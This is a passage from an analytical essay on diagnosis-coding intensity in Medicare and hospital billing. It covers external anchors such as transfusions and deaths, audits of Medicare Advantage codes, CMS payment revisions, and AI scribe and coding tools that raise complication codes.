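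The most practical use of coding statistics may be to decide where auditors should look. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity so that CMS can audit the highest first.

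## Checking codes against treatments, laboratory results and deaths

A ranking by coding intensity can direct an auditor to a plan, but testing whether its members have the coded diseases takes evidence from outside the codes. Illness usually leaves other traces. Patients with severe anemia get transfusions, patients with failing kidneys have abnormal blood tests, and very sick patients die more often. An external anchor is a fact of this kind, which someone recorded independently of the diagnosis code. The method rests on a simple relation:

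anchor events = true cases × anchor events per true case

In a hypothetical example, a hospital records respiratory failure for 200 patients in one year and 300 a few years later, while the number it puts on ventilators stays at 60. If the share of true cases that need a ventilator hasn't changed, the number of true cases hasn't either, so the extra 100 codes come from a change in coding. The hospital may have started to exaggerate, or it may have had 300 true cases in both years and missed 100 of them in the first.

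The conclusion depends on a stable link between the illness and the anchor. If doctors had begun to treat many of these patients with oxygen masks instead of ventilators, all 100 extra cases could be new and real.

### Pneumonia patients who became sepsis patients

Between 2003 and 2009, American hospitals seemed to get much better at treating pneumonia. In 2012 Lindenauer and colleagues checked whether they had by adding patients with a principal diagnosis of respiratory failure or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and only a secondary diagnosis of pneumonia.

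| Principal diagnosis | Stays per 1,000 people, 2003 | Stays per 1,000 people, 2009 | Hospital death rate, 2003 | Hospital death rate, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis, with pneumonia | 0.4 | 1.1 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure, with pneumonia | 0.44 | 0.48 | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| All three | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

The death rate fell in each of the three groups but rose slightly in all three combined. This can happen when coders move patients of middling severity from one group to another. For example, 60 of 900 patients coded as pneumonia might die, and 30 of 100 coded as sepsis. If coders move 50 of the sicker pneumonia patients to sepsis, including 10 of the 60 who die, the pneumonia death rate drops from 6.7 to 5.9 percent and the sepsis rate from 30 to 27 percent, but total deaths stay at 90.

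Hospitals had a financial reason to prefer the sepsis code. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* (Gluckman, Spinelli and colleagues, 2020) puts the average 2012 payment at Medicare's rates at about $10,000 for a sepsis stay and $5,600 for a pneumonia stay. But doctors were also learning to recognize sepsis, and the death rates can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the higher payment.

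Ruhnke, Perraillon and Cutler (2013), in *Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial*, replied that most of the improvement in pneumonia care came before 2003. They combined the same three groups for 1993 to 2005 and adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. The odds of death fell by 50 percent among patients with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia and by 30 percent in the combined group. They pointed to wider vaccination of older people and better treatment, since the share of patients who received the recommended antibiotics rose from 54 to 88 percent between 1992 and 2004.

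The reply is persuasive about the direction, but the 30 percent is probably too high. It is adjusted for other illnesses using diagnosis codes, and several of those illnesses became more common in the data over the period. Without any adjustment, Ruhnke and colleagues' counts give death rates of 8.4 percent for 1993 to 1995 and 7.3 percent for 2003 to 2005, which means the odds of death fell by only about 14 percent. The adjusted fall is larger either because patients had become older or sicker or because hospitals had started to record more of their illnesses. Lindenauer's result also depends on whether coded illnesses are included in the adjustment. When they are included along with age and sex, the combined death rate falls from 8.3 to 7.8 percent instead of rising.

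### Sepsis in claims and in clinical data

Deaths are a crude anchor because many things affect them. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) built a more specific anchor from the electronic records of 409 hospitals. They counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors took a blood culture, gave new antibiotics for at least four days (fewer if the patient died or left for hospice sooner), and found signs of organ failure within two days of the culture. Those signs included a new need for a ventilator or for drugs to raise blood pressure, and sharp changes in blood tests of the kidneys, liver or platelets.

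From 2009 to 2014, the number of patients who met these criteria was stable, with a statistically insignificant rise of 0.6 percent a year. Codes for severe sepsis and septic shock rose by 10.3 percent a year, or about 63 percent over the five years. The death rate among sepsis patients fell by 7.0 percent a year in the claims, compared with 3.3 percent in the clinical data.

Most of the codes were nevertheless correct. Physicians reread 510 records without knowing the codes and found that about 75 percent of the patients with an explicit sepsis code had sepsis. Missing codes were the larger problem. Only 32 percent of the patients with sepsis had such a code, while 70 percent met the clinical criteria. Hospitals could therefore add many sepsis codes without adding a false one.

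Whether they did so is harder to establish. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with a sepsis code rose from 24.9 to 30.5 percent. If the number of these patients was stable, they received only about a fifth more sepsis codes, so much of the growth in codes probably came from patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think hospitals were recognizing milder cases. This is plausible, because the cases that the criteria missed tended to be mild, but exaggerated diagnoses would produce the same pattern.

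### Severe codes without more deaths

Gluckman and colleagues looked for the same kind of mismatch across 62 million hospital stays between 2012 and 2016. They examined the 20 families of payment groups that accounted for the most money. In 15 of them, the share of stays with a major complication, or at the equivalent top level, rose. If patients had become sicker, their comorbidity scores (which summarize a patient's other illnesses) and death rates should also have risen. But comorbidity scores rose in only 4 families, stayed the same in 10 and fell in 6. Death rates rose in 2 of the 19 families with usable data, stayed the same in 9 and fell in 8. The shift in coding added at least $1.2 billion to payments in 2016, or about 1 percent.

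Individual families are more informative than the totals. Among patients who received a drug-coated stent for a blocked heart artery, the top level's share of stays grew from 17.9 to 25.2 percent. Comorbidity scores and death rates also rose, so these patients may well have been sicker. Among heart failure patients, the top level's share grew almost as quickly, but comorbidity scores did not change and the death rate fell.

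The comorbidity scores come from the diagnosis codes on the same claims, so they are not really an external anchor. They mostly show that hospitals were adding the one code that raises the payment without adding many others. Deaths are independent of the codes, but Gluckman and colleagues adjusted the death rates with the comorbidity scores and measured them among patients at the top level. The rate would fall if hospitals moved milder patients into that level or if treatment improved. Gluckman and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may only have been recording illnesses they used to leave out.

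Some top levels depend on treatment instead of a written diagnosis. In the sepsis and respiratory disease families, a patient reaches the top level only after more than 96 hours on a ventilator. The share of stays at the top level fell in both families, but rose by more than 2 percent a quarter in pneumonia and heart failure, where a written diagnosis is enough. This difference is consistent with the idea that categories that are hard to fake are also hard to inflate. For sepsis, a growing number of mild cases could also explain the fall, because it would shrink the share of patients on ventilators.

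### How a longer claim form lowered readmission rates

Coding can also drift without anyone intending it. In March 2010 a new federal law set up penalties for hospitals where too many patients returned within 30 days after treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The penalties began in October 2012. To avoid punishing hospitals for treating sick people, Medicare compares the actual readmission rate with the rate it would predict from the patients' age, sex and earlier diagnoses:

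risk-adjusted rate = average rate × (actual rate / predicted rate)

The risk-adjusted rate fell quickly after the law passed, and the program gained a reputation as a success. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, traced about half of the extra decline to a change in the electronic claim form:

1. Until the end of 2010, most claims had room for nine or ten diagnoses. In November 2010, 81 percent of hospital stays listed nine or ten.
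2. In January 2011, CMS encouraged hospitals to switch to a new format with room for 25. That month, 70 percent of stays listed eleven or more.
3. Medicare's prediction uses diagnoses from the year before the stay, so the longer lists made patients look sicker and raised the predicted rate.
4. A higher predicted rate lowers the risk-adjusted rate even if just as many patients return.

For example, if the average and actual rates are both 20 percent, raising the predicted rate from 20 to 21 percent lowers the risk-adjusted rate from 20 to about 19 percent.

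Ody and colleagues then recalculated the predictions using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim, which made the years comparable. With all diagnoses, the decline between the law's passage and the first penalties was 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before. With nine diagnoses, the difference was 0.54 points a year, or 48 percent smaller.

Even the remaining decline may not be due to the penalties. Readmissions fell by a similar proportion for conditions the program did not cover and at exempt hospitals. Ody and colleagues conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by roughly half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

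They do not think hospitals were gaming the measure. The jump happened within two months, just as the form changed. The share of stays with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly moved, even though hospitals had always had room to add codes to those stays. Later changes are less clear. MedPAC found that risk-adjusted readmissions kept falling after 2014, and it still considers how much coding contributed to be a key question.

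An AI incident database could produce the same illusion if its form went from allowing one category per incident to allowing five. Counts in many categories would jump even if the AI systems hadn't changed. An analyst could correct for this by counting only the first category listed for each incident, as long as people put the main one first. Ody and colleagues could rely on a similar habit, because hospitals tended to list the diagnoses that mattered most for the prediction near the top.

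### Diagnoses with no other record of care

The simplest check on private plans' diagnosis codes is whether the member received any care for the disease. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage* (2024) found 1.7 million members whose 2022 records listed a diagnosis only on a health risk assessment, or on a chart review linked to one, with no visit, test, procedure or supply for it that year. These diagnoses brought the plans an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023. Thirteen conditions, including serious chronic illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure, accounted for three-quarters of the money. For 19,028 of these members, the plans had no record of any care except a single assessment.

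Assessments in members' homes earned plans an average of $1,869 each, compared with $365 for those in clinics. Plans or their contractors often carry out the home visits, so the member's own doctor may not be involved.

Twenty companies with half of all members received 80 percent of the money. UnitedHealth Group and Humana together received more than $5.4 billion, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *OIG report finds insurers collected billions* (2024). KFF Health News' *Watchdog Calls for Tighter Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Home Visits* reports that UnitedHealthcare received about two-thirds of the payments from home visits and chart reviews, though it covered only 28 percent of members.

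In an earlier report, the inspector general put the payments at $9.2 billion in one year, according to AJMC's *HHS Investigation Finds Medicare Insurers Drew $9.2 Billion Through Controversial Billing Practices*. The lower figure for 2023 leaves out chart reviews that had no link to an assessment, so it is not evidence of improvement.

A diagnosis with no follow-up may be false, but the member may also have had the disease and gone without care, or received care that the plan failed to report. The inspector general did not read the medical records and could not see treatment outside the plans, such as care from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). That gap could matter a good deal, because about one million veterans were in private Medicare plans, according to Weaver, McGinty and colleagues (2024) of the Wall Street Journal. A veteran treated for heart failure by the VA would look untreated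 in the plan's data.

CMS declined to restrict payment for diagnoses from home visits, partly because the HHS inspector general had not checked the records and partly because the data do not reliably identify such visits. The inspector general still lists all three of its 2024 recommendations as unimplemented.

### Using an anchor to choose which records to read

Auditors can deal with some of this uncertainty by using the anchor to pick suspicious cases and then reading the records. The HHS inspector general did this in *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026). An acute stroke requires prompt hospital treatment, so a real one should appear in a hospital's data. In 2020, 773,999 members of private plans had a code for an acute stroke. For 240,401 of them, the code came only from a doctor's claim, and no hospital record that year showed a stroke.

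The auditors sampled 97 of these members and found that none of the codes were supported. For 93 members, the medical record did not support the diagnosis, and for the other four, the plan could not find the record. In earlier audits of individual plans, codes for 1,146 of 1,185 members had failed the same kind of check. The inspector general estimated that Medicare had overpaid $462 million for 2021.

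Many of these errors may be innocent. The usual mistake is to code a past stroke as a current one instead of using the correct "history of" code, which brings no extra payment. Like other targeted samples, this one covers only flagged codes, and fewer than a third of the members with a stroke code had a flagged one.

The inspector general uses similar tests for other diseases. The law firm WilmerHale's article *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes audits of codes for certain cancers in patients who had no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months. It reports that more than 90 percent of the stroke and heart attack codes in past audits lacked support.

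### Serious diseases without treatment

In the Wall Street Journal, Weaver and colleagues used Medicare's data to check diagnoses against treatments on a much larger scale. They estimated that insurers received about $50 billion from 2019 through 2021 for diagnoses that only the insurers had added. They then examined diseases for which the right treatment is clear. Everyone with HIV, for example, should take antiretroviral drugs. Nearly all Medicare patients whose own doctors had diagnosed HIV were taking them, compared with fewer than 17 percent of those whose diagnosis came from an insurer.

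Other codes conflicted with treatment that patients had already received. More than 66,000 people were given a code for diabetic cataracts after having cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens with a plastic one. The other eye can still develop a cataract, so a careful check of these codes has to cover both eyes. Nearly 50,000 people had completed a course of drugs that almost always cures hepatitis C, but insurers reported more than half of them as still infected in a later year. In another case, a nurse diagnosed a woman with diabetic cataracts during a visit in which the nurse also tested her for diabetes and the result was negative.

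UnitedHealth called the Journal's analysis inaccurate and biased. It said its plans record diseases more completely and find them earlier than doctors in traditional Medicare do. According to its internal data for 2022, the HIV treatment rate was more than three times the Journal's figure. The company also argued that the pandemic had interrupted care and that some patients started treatment in later years. Humana said its HIV patients diagnosed through home visits were treated at a far higher rate than the Journal had found. It also objected that the Journal's total for Humana's payments left out chart reviews that removed diagnoses. AHIP said government audits had found insurers' diagnoses to be highly accurate.

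The objections about timing don't fit the data well, though they are reasonable in principle. Weaver and colleagues found low treatment rates at UnitedHealth before the pandemic, and hardly any of the untreated patients started the drugs later. The company's own figure is not very reassuring either, because if the Journal's rate for UnitedHealth was close to the overall 17 percent, tripling it would still leave almost half of these patients untreated for a deadly infection. AHIP's claim is compatible with the Journal's findings, because a plan can have a low overall error rate and still have many errors among untreated diagnoses.

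### When anchors fail

Some conditions need no treatment, so a lack of treatment doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. Senile purpura, a tendency of older people to bruise, is harmless, but the diagnosis used to bring insurers about $1,900 a year. Weaver and colleagues found that UnitedHealth's doctors diagnosed it 28 times as often in the company's own Medicare Advantage members as in their traditional Medicare patients. Treatment records also can't confirm secondary hyperaldosteronism, a hormonal disorder, in heart failure patients, because they get the same treatment with or without the diagnosis. In the inspector general's data, 74 percent of the members who had this diagnosis from an assessment or linked chart review had received it through a home visit. Treatment records are therefore least useful for checking some of the codes that are easiest to add.

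Better treatment can hide a real increase in illness. If the number of patients with a disease rises by 20 percent and a new drug cuts their risk of death by a sixth, the number of deaths stays the same. An auditor who relied on deaths would wrongly attribute the whole increase in diagnoses to coding.

Medical practice can also change what gets recorded. Rhee and colleagues left the lactate blood test out of their main trend because hospitals were ordering it more often every year. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5 percent a year instead of staying flat. They also assumed that a missing laboratory result was normal, since doctors tend not to order tests they see no need for. Changes in care affected the count of hospital deaths too, because more sepsis patients were leaving for hospice. When they counted those patients along with the deaths, the improvement in mortality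 was no longer statistically significant.

Finally, an anchor can lose its value once rewards or penalties depend on it. When Medicare began penalizing readmissions, observers worried that hospitals would keep returning patients in the emergency department or under observation, where they would not count as readmitted. Ruhnke and colleagues note that publishing hospital death rates in the United Kingdom led to a large increase in palliative care codes, because deaths with that code did not count toward the rate. Similarly, if an auditor began to grade an AI company on customer refunds, the company could make refunds harder to get.

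This affects how Medicare could turn the inspector general's anchors into payment rules. One proposal would pay for a diagnosis from a home visit only if the record contains evidence that the plan took meaningful steps to connect the member with care. Depending on what CMS accepted as evidence, a plan might meet this requirement with a referral and a phone call. Another proposal would stop payment for an acute stroke that appears on no hospital record. Inventing a hospital stay to get around that rule would be much harder.

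## What happened when Medicare revised its categories and payment rules

Medicare can change its categories or what it pays for them, instead of catching doubtful codes one at a time. It has done this for hospitals and private plans since 2008, and has usually forecast how coding would change as a result.

### Finer payment groups for hospitals

In fiscal 2008 Medicare began to replace its 538 hospital payment groups with 745 new ones, the MS-DRGs. Medicare wanted to move money toward hospitals with costlier patients, and MedPAC noted in a comment letter that total payments should have stayed the same. But under the new groups, a hospital could also earn more just by asking its doctors to document diagnoses more specifically. For example, "heart failure" as a secondary diagnosis did not raise the payment, while "acute systolic heart failure" counted as a major complication.

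CMS's actuaries looked at earlier overhauls of the groups and at Maryland, which had recently adopted its own severity-graded system. They predicted that documentation and coding would eventually raise payments by 4.8 percent, according to MedPAC (2010). CMS planned to offset the rise in advance by cutting rates by 1.2 percent in 2008 and 1.8 percent in each of the next two years.

Hospitals thought the forecast was too high. In an advisory to its members, the American Hospital Association (AHA 2007) put the cuts at more than $20 billion over five years and used the word "claims" when describing CMS's forecast of the coding effect. Congress sided with the hospitals and reduced the first two cuts to 0.6 and 0.9 percent (CMS 2009).

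The forecast was too low. Relias Media's *CMS proposes few coding, reporting changes in IPPS* reports the actuaries' finding that coding had raised payments by 2.5 percent in 2008 without a matching change in how sick patients were. By the following year, CMS (2010) had calculated that it needed a permanent cut of 3.9 percent on top of the 1.5 percent already taken. Coding had therefore raised payments by about 5.4 percent after two years, more than the actuaries had expected in the long run.

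The early cuts were too small, so CMS also had overpayments to recover. The table shows a hospital that would have received $100 million a year if coding had not changed.

| Fiscal year | Rise from coding | Cuts so far | Excess payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.5% | 0.6% | $1.9 million |
| 2009 | 5.4% | 1.5% | $3.9 million |

The two excesses add up to 5.8 percent of a year's payments, the amount CMS said it had to recover. Recovering that amount would not stop future overpayments, so CMS also needed the permanent cut. For fiscal 2011 it took half of the recovery, 2.9 percent, and postponed the permanent cut. In its proposal, CMS (2010) called it prudent to phase the adjustments in. The hospital in the example would have received about $101 million that year, still more than it should have, even with the recovery deducted.

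MedPAC estimated the overpayment at $6.9 billion for 2008 and 2009 and expected another $4.8 billion in 2010. The American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 required CMS to recover $11 billion over four years.

The hospitals were wrong about the size of the effect, but this doesn't mean they cheated. CMS attributed the 2008 rise almost entirely to better recording of complications and comorbidities, so many of the new codes may have been accurate. The episode is good evidence that coding shifts within a year toward distinctions that begin to raise payments, but weaker evidence of upcoding. The shift wasn't a one-time adjustment, since Crespin and colleagues found that the most severe category of stays was still growing in 2019.

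The actuaries' forecast was within a percentage point of the result, probably because they could draw on earlier revisions. An AI auditor planning to change a taxonomy could estimate the drift the same way, but only if someone had measured the drift after a previous change.

### The same cut for every plan

Congress made a cut of this kind permanent for private plans. The minimum reduction in risk scores reached its full 5.9 percent in 2018. According to MedPAC estimates cited by Georgetown CHIR, even with the cut, heavier coding raised payments by about 4 percent in 2018 and 2019 and by about 10 percent in 2022 and 2023.

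The cut does little to discourage coding because it is the same percentage for every plan. A diagnosis that would have brought a plan $2,400 a year still brings $2,258. If a plan codes exactly as doctors in traditional Medicare do, it receives 5.9 percent too little and needs risk scores 6.3 percent higher to make up the difference. The cut therefore gives even cautious plans a reason to search for more diagnoses.

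Raising the cut would not solve this. Suppose two plans of equal size have scores 2 percent and 18 percent higher than their members would have in traditional Medicare, for an average of 10 percent.

| | Light coder | Heavy coder |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 2% too much | 18% too much |
| After the current 5.9% cut | 4% too little | 11% too much |
| After a 9.1% cut, which removes the average excess | 7% too little | 7% too much |

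The larger cut makes total payments correct but leaves the light coder even worse off. MedPAC points out that heavy coders can use the extra money to offer more benefits and attract members from other plans.

CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) records that several commenters asked for tiered cuts, with larger ones for plans that code more heavily. Supporters of a targeted approach argued that the uniform cut favors large insurers over small ones. CMS replied that applying the minimum cut uniformly was sufficient for 2027.

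Tiers would be hard to run because CMS would have to estimate coding intensity for each plan, and a plan that specializes in very sick people could look like a heavy coder. Differences in how sick enrollees are partly cancel out across the whole program, but they may not within one plan. Even so, a few broad tiers that affected only the most extreme coders would probably be fairer than a single rate.

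Other commenters wanted CMS to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses, since plans can't inflate a member's age. A plan now loses 5.9 percent of its payment even for a member with no coded diagnoses. CMS answered that it was applying the cut as the law requires.

MedPAC has recommended a different approach since 2016. Medicare would calculate risk scores from two years of diagnoses instead of one, leave out diagnoses from health risk assessments, and then cut private plans' scores by whatever difference in coding remained between them and traditional Medicare. A doctor in traditional Medicare who omits a patient's diabetes one year may well have recorded it the year before, so adding a second year would fill some of the gaps in the traditional data and reduce the difference even if private plans coded as before.

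### Fewer diagnoses that pay

V28, which CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026, changed the categories themselves. About 7,800 diagnosis codes now raise a risk score, down from about 9,800, but V28 sorts them into more categories than before. Malnutrition and angina, which had remained after the cuts to the original model, no longer raise payments. Medicare also now pays the same amount for diabetes with or without complications. Kronick and Welch had found that diabetes with kidney or circulation problems was one of the diagnoses that multiplied in the fastest-growing contracts.

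The revision affects accurate diagnoses as well as inflated ones. A plan can no longer profit from calling a thin member malnourished, but it also gets nothing extra for a member who really is malnourished. Medicare pays the plan no more for a member whose diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet than for one whose diabetes is under control, even if the first member's care costs more.

MedPAC's estimate that V28 lowered coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points a year is the best available measure of the benefit. According to Georgetown CHIR, MedPAC reported that the reduction was greatest among the plans that had coded most heavily, which a uniform cut cannot achieve. But the published figures exaggerate V28's effect. In 2025 MedPAC put that year's coding intensity at 16.4 percent, and in 2026 it revised the figure to 12.5 percent, partly because new data showed that risk scores had been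 growing more slowly than it had assumed.

In 2024, when V28 was one-third phased in, coding intensity at eight of the ten largest insurers was still at least 5 percentage points above CMS's cut, according to MedPAC.

V28 did not lead to a general loss of benefits. Plans adjusted their bids, and the rebates that pay for extra benefits reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026. But 1.8 million people in 2024 had plans that were not available in 2025, according to AMGA, an association of medical groups cited in Fierce Healthcare's *CMS gives Medicare Advantage rates a 2.48% bump for 2027 plan year*. Plans close for many reasons, so this number doesn't measure the effect of V28.

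It is too early to know how far coding will shift to the diagnoses that still raise payments, because MedPAC's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections. Companies already sell training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for V28. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS forecasts that the underlying coding trend will raise private plans' risk scores by 2.5 percent in 2027, and that traditional Medicare's scores will rise by about 1.6 percent a year. As a rough estimate, if both rates hold and the difference is due to coding, the gap would widen by nearly 1 point a year, and plans would undo V28's effect in about ten years.

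### Diagnoses without a visit

When a plan submits a diagnosis from a chart review, the record is linked if it identifies the visit the diagnosis came from and unlinked if it does not. In April 2026 CMS decided that diagnoses from unlinked records will no longer count toward risk scores, starting with payments for 2027.

The main evidence for the change came from CMS's attempt to match unlinked records to reported visits. Plans had submitted 88.8 million of these records for 2024 payments. For about 85 percent of them, CMS found no reported visit with the same member, the same billing provider and a date within three days.

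Most commenters opposed an exclusion without exceptions. They argued that technical problems can prevent a plan from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit, and that smaller and regional plans would suffer most. But Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments* (2026) reports that health policy watchers thought the change could affect larger insurers more, since payments could fall at companies accustomed to mining charts. Healthcare Dive reported that some large insurers were open to limits on chart reviews. AHIP (2026) supported limits on unlinked records in principle but objected to the combined effect of all the changes proposed for 2027.

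CMS allowed one exception, for members who were with a different insurer the year before. Their new plan can still use unlinked records because it may not have the old visit data. The exception reduces the expected effect on payments from 1.78 to 1.53 percent. CMS's actuaries had predicted savings of more than $7 billion in 2027.

Plans may be able to avoid much of the loss. One commenter warned that they could recover the excluded diagnoses by converting unlinked records into linked ones. CMS replied that the policy was meant to show which service each diagnosis came from, not to have a specific effect on risk scores. It added that plans should have reported most of the unlinked records as visits or could link them to existing visits.

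If plans do link these records to visits, Medicare will save less than it hopes, but auditors will be able to read the note from each visit and see whether it supports the diagnosis. They can't do this with an unlinked record because it doesn't identify a particular visit.

The new rule does not cover diagnoses from linked chart reviews or health risk assessments. In 2024, the inspector general questioned $7.5 billion in payments that came from these diagnoses. Some commenters asked CMS to exclude assessments with no related treatment, as well as linked chart reviews, but CMS kept both in the final notice.

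CMS also excluded diagnoses from telephone calls without video. AMGA objected to this too, but CMS expects no effect on average payments because its guidance already barred such diagnoses.

Nobody can yet measure how plans have responded. They have until at least January 31, 2028 to submit the data for 2027 payments.

### What revision does to comparisons over time

Comparing one year with another is one of the main reasons to have standard categories, and each revision makes it harder. CMS publishes the average risk score in traditional Medicare under both V28 and a 2017 model that it still uses in part for a small program for frail older people.

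| Year | Average score, 2017 model | Average score, V28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.053 | 0.968 |
| 2025 | 1.155 | 1.045 |
| Increase | 9.7% | 8.0% |

Each row describes the same people. Risk rose under both models, but by different amounts. An analyst who took the 2021 figure from the old model and the 2025 figure from V28 would wrongly conclude that risk had fallen by almost 1 percent.

CMS can compare the years because it keeps the diagnoses and can score them under either model. This works as long as the diagnosis codes stay the same. When the United States switched to ICD-10 in 2015, Crespin and colleagues had to use an assumption to bridge the gap in their series.

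Rescoring also can't recover details that nobody recorded. Before 2008, hospitals had little reason to record the exact type of a patient's heart failure, so if an analyst sorts the 2007 claims into MS-DRGs, those patients will look less sick than they were.

The normalization factor, which corrects for drift in traditional Medicare's risk scores, also involves some judgment. For 2027 it is 1.079, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025. CMS had proposed 1.083, based on a trend that also included 2021, but commenters objected that scores that year were still recovering from the pandemic. Leaving out 2021 raised payments to plans by about 0.4 percent, or roughly $2 billion.

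Keeping old categories and prices has drawbacks too. CMS proposed to update V28 for 2027 with diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024, then withdrew the plan to give insurers more time to adjust, so V28 will continue to rely on data from 2018 and 2019. CMS considers V28 accurate enough for now but acknowledges that it is becoming less able to predict current costs, and that waiting will make the next update more disruptive. Partly because of the withdrawal, plans can expect payments to rise by an average of 2.48 percent, or more than $13 billion, before any growth in coding. Under the original proposals, payments would have risen by 0.09 percent.

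Some objections to the update had merit. In 2024 Medicare spent heavily on skin substitutes, which are costly wound coverings. Only about 56,000 people in traditional Medicare had extremely high spending on them, but the update would have raised the average coefficient for skin conditions by 42.9 percent. When CMS recalculated it with skin substitute prices 90 percent lower, the increase was 9.5 percent. Newer data can let one year's billing problems affect what Medicare pays for a category. However, the lower prices changed plans' overall risk scores by only 0.1 percent, so the problem was a better argument for correcting the update than for dropping it.

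The update would have changed the coefficients mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare had also begun to code more intensively. Without an update, Medicare keeps paying the old prices for categories that now include milder cases.

CMS may eventually replace the model. *CMS pitches star ratings reform in 2027 Medicare Advantage rule*, from Becker's, quotes the agency's admission that the current system may encourage plans to invest in coding, and reports that the agency is exploring a "next-generation" model that could use artificial intelligence. If the new model relied on more than a published list of codes, plans might find it harder to game, but they would also find it harder to check whether Medicare had paid them correctly.

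Large changes can also lead to lawsuits. In November 2026, CMS proposed overhauling the rules for private plans, including changes to quality ratings that would cut payments by more than $100 billion over a decade. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* that litigation is almost certain.

An AI auditor who grades systems on a fixed list of failures would face the same choice between keeping an outdated list and revising it, which would make new results harder to compare with old ones. Relabeling stored transcripts under each new list would reduce this problem. But the old transcripts would still come from systems that developers had tuned to the old list, so a newly added failure might look common in them only because developers had no reason to prevent it at the time.

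## AI tools that write notes and suggest codes: evidence from billing data

Hospitals and doctors have started to use AI tools that write clinical notes and others that pick billing codes from those notes. Billing data therefore show what happens when an AI system sorts its output into a standard taxonomy with prices attached. Most of the evidence comes from commercial insurers, but many of them also pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group, so the incentives resemble Medicare's.

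### From a recorded visit to a claim

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed both kinds of tool in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026). According to the report, an AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model drafts a written summary from the recording. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before signing it.

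After the visit, a coding tool searches the note, the laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems for diagnoses that could go on the claim. Tools that suggest codes to a human coder are already common, and newer ones can assign codes on their own.

Suppose a patient loses some blood during bowel surgery, and her hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) falls from 12 to 9. Her surgeon notices and orders another blood test but writes nothing about anemia. Under the ICD-10-CM rules, a coder can't report a diagnosis from the laboratory value alone. But a coding tool can flag the value within seconds and prompt the surgeon to confirm "acute blood loss anemia". If the surgeon agrees, the claim gains a complication and may move to a higher-paying group.

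A busy human coder might have missed the low value or decided it wasn't worth a query. A tool can flag every such case with almost no effort, so even a hospital that follows the rules may report many more complications.

### More anemia codes, few extra transfusions

In 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a network of 31 independent health insurers, published two studies of hospital claims. Its members pay these claims and would save money if hospitals coded less.

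*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed commercial hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, looking only at payment groups with more than one severity level. In the tenth of hospitals where coded complexity grew fastest, the share of stays with a complication or comorbidity rose 13 percentage points, from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with 4.2 points in the other hospitals.

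Wennberg and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of the growth in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. They link the rise in coding to AI mainly by its timing, but their quarterly figures make this link look weak. They treat 2022 and 2023 as the period before significant AI adoption. In the fast-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays rose by about 1.2 percentage points a quarter through the end of 2023 and about 1.1 points a quarter after that. If AI had caused most of the rise, one would expect faster growth after 2023. Some of these hospitals may have adopted the tools early, but the study does not give adoption dates for individual hospitals.

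For childbirth, Wennberg and colleagues compared codes for anemia after heavy bleeding against an external anchor, blood transfusions. They split hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays with this code had grown by at least 30 percent.

| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growing hospitals, 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
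| Anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Anemia codes per transfusion | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat, but transfusions rose by half in the fast-growing hospitals, which could mean that more patients had serious bleeding. These hospitals also began with fewer anemia codes per transfusion than the others, so they had probably been leaving some anemia cases uncoded.

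Measured against the other hospitals' ratio of about seven codes per transfusion, the 8.3-point rise in anemia codes splits roughly into a little under 2 points of catching up, about 3 points of extra illness and about 3 points beyond what the transfusions would predict. The split is crude because the transfusion rates are small and rounded, and the other hospitals' coding may also be wrong. Still, it suggests that all three explanations could be true at the same hospitals.

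A missing transfusion is also weak evidence about an individual patient. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that the analysis depends on an assumption about how doctors treat this anemia. The table supports that criticism, since even the hospitals with little growth reported about seven anemia codes for every transfusion.

One Blue Cross insurer also checked patients' charts at a hospital system whose anemia codes had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays between 2022 and 2024. Working with an obstetrician, it found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of false or exaggerated codes in either study, but the insurer picked an extreme outlier, so the result doesn't apply to hospitals in general. If the audited cases were typical of that system, up to about 4.7 percent of its maternity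 patients met the criteria in 2024. That is more than the 2.9 percent who had the code in 2022, so the system may have undercoded anemia that year.

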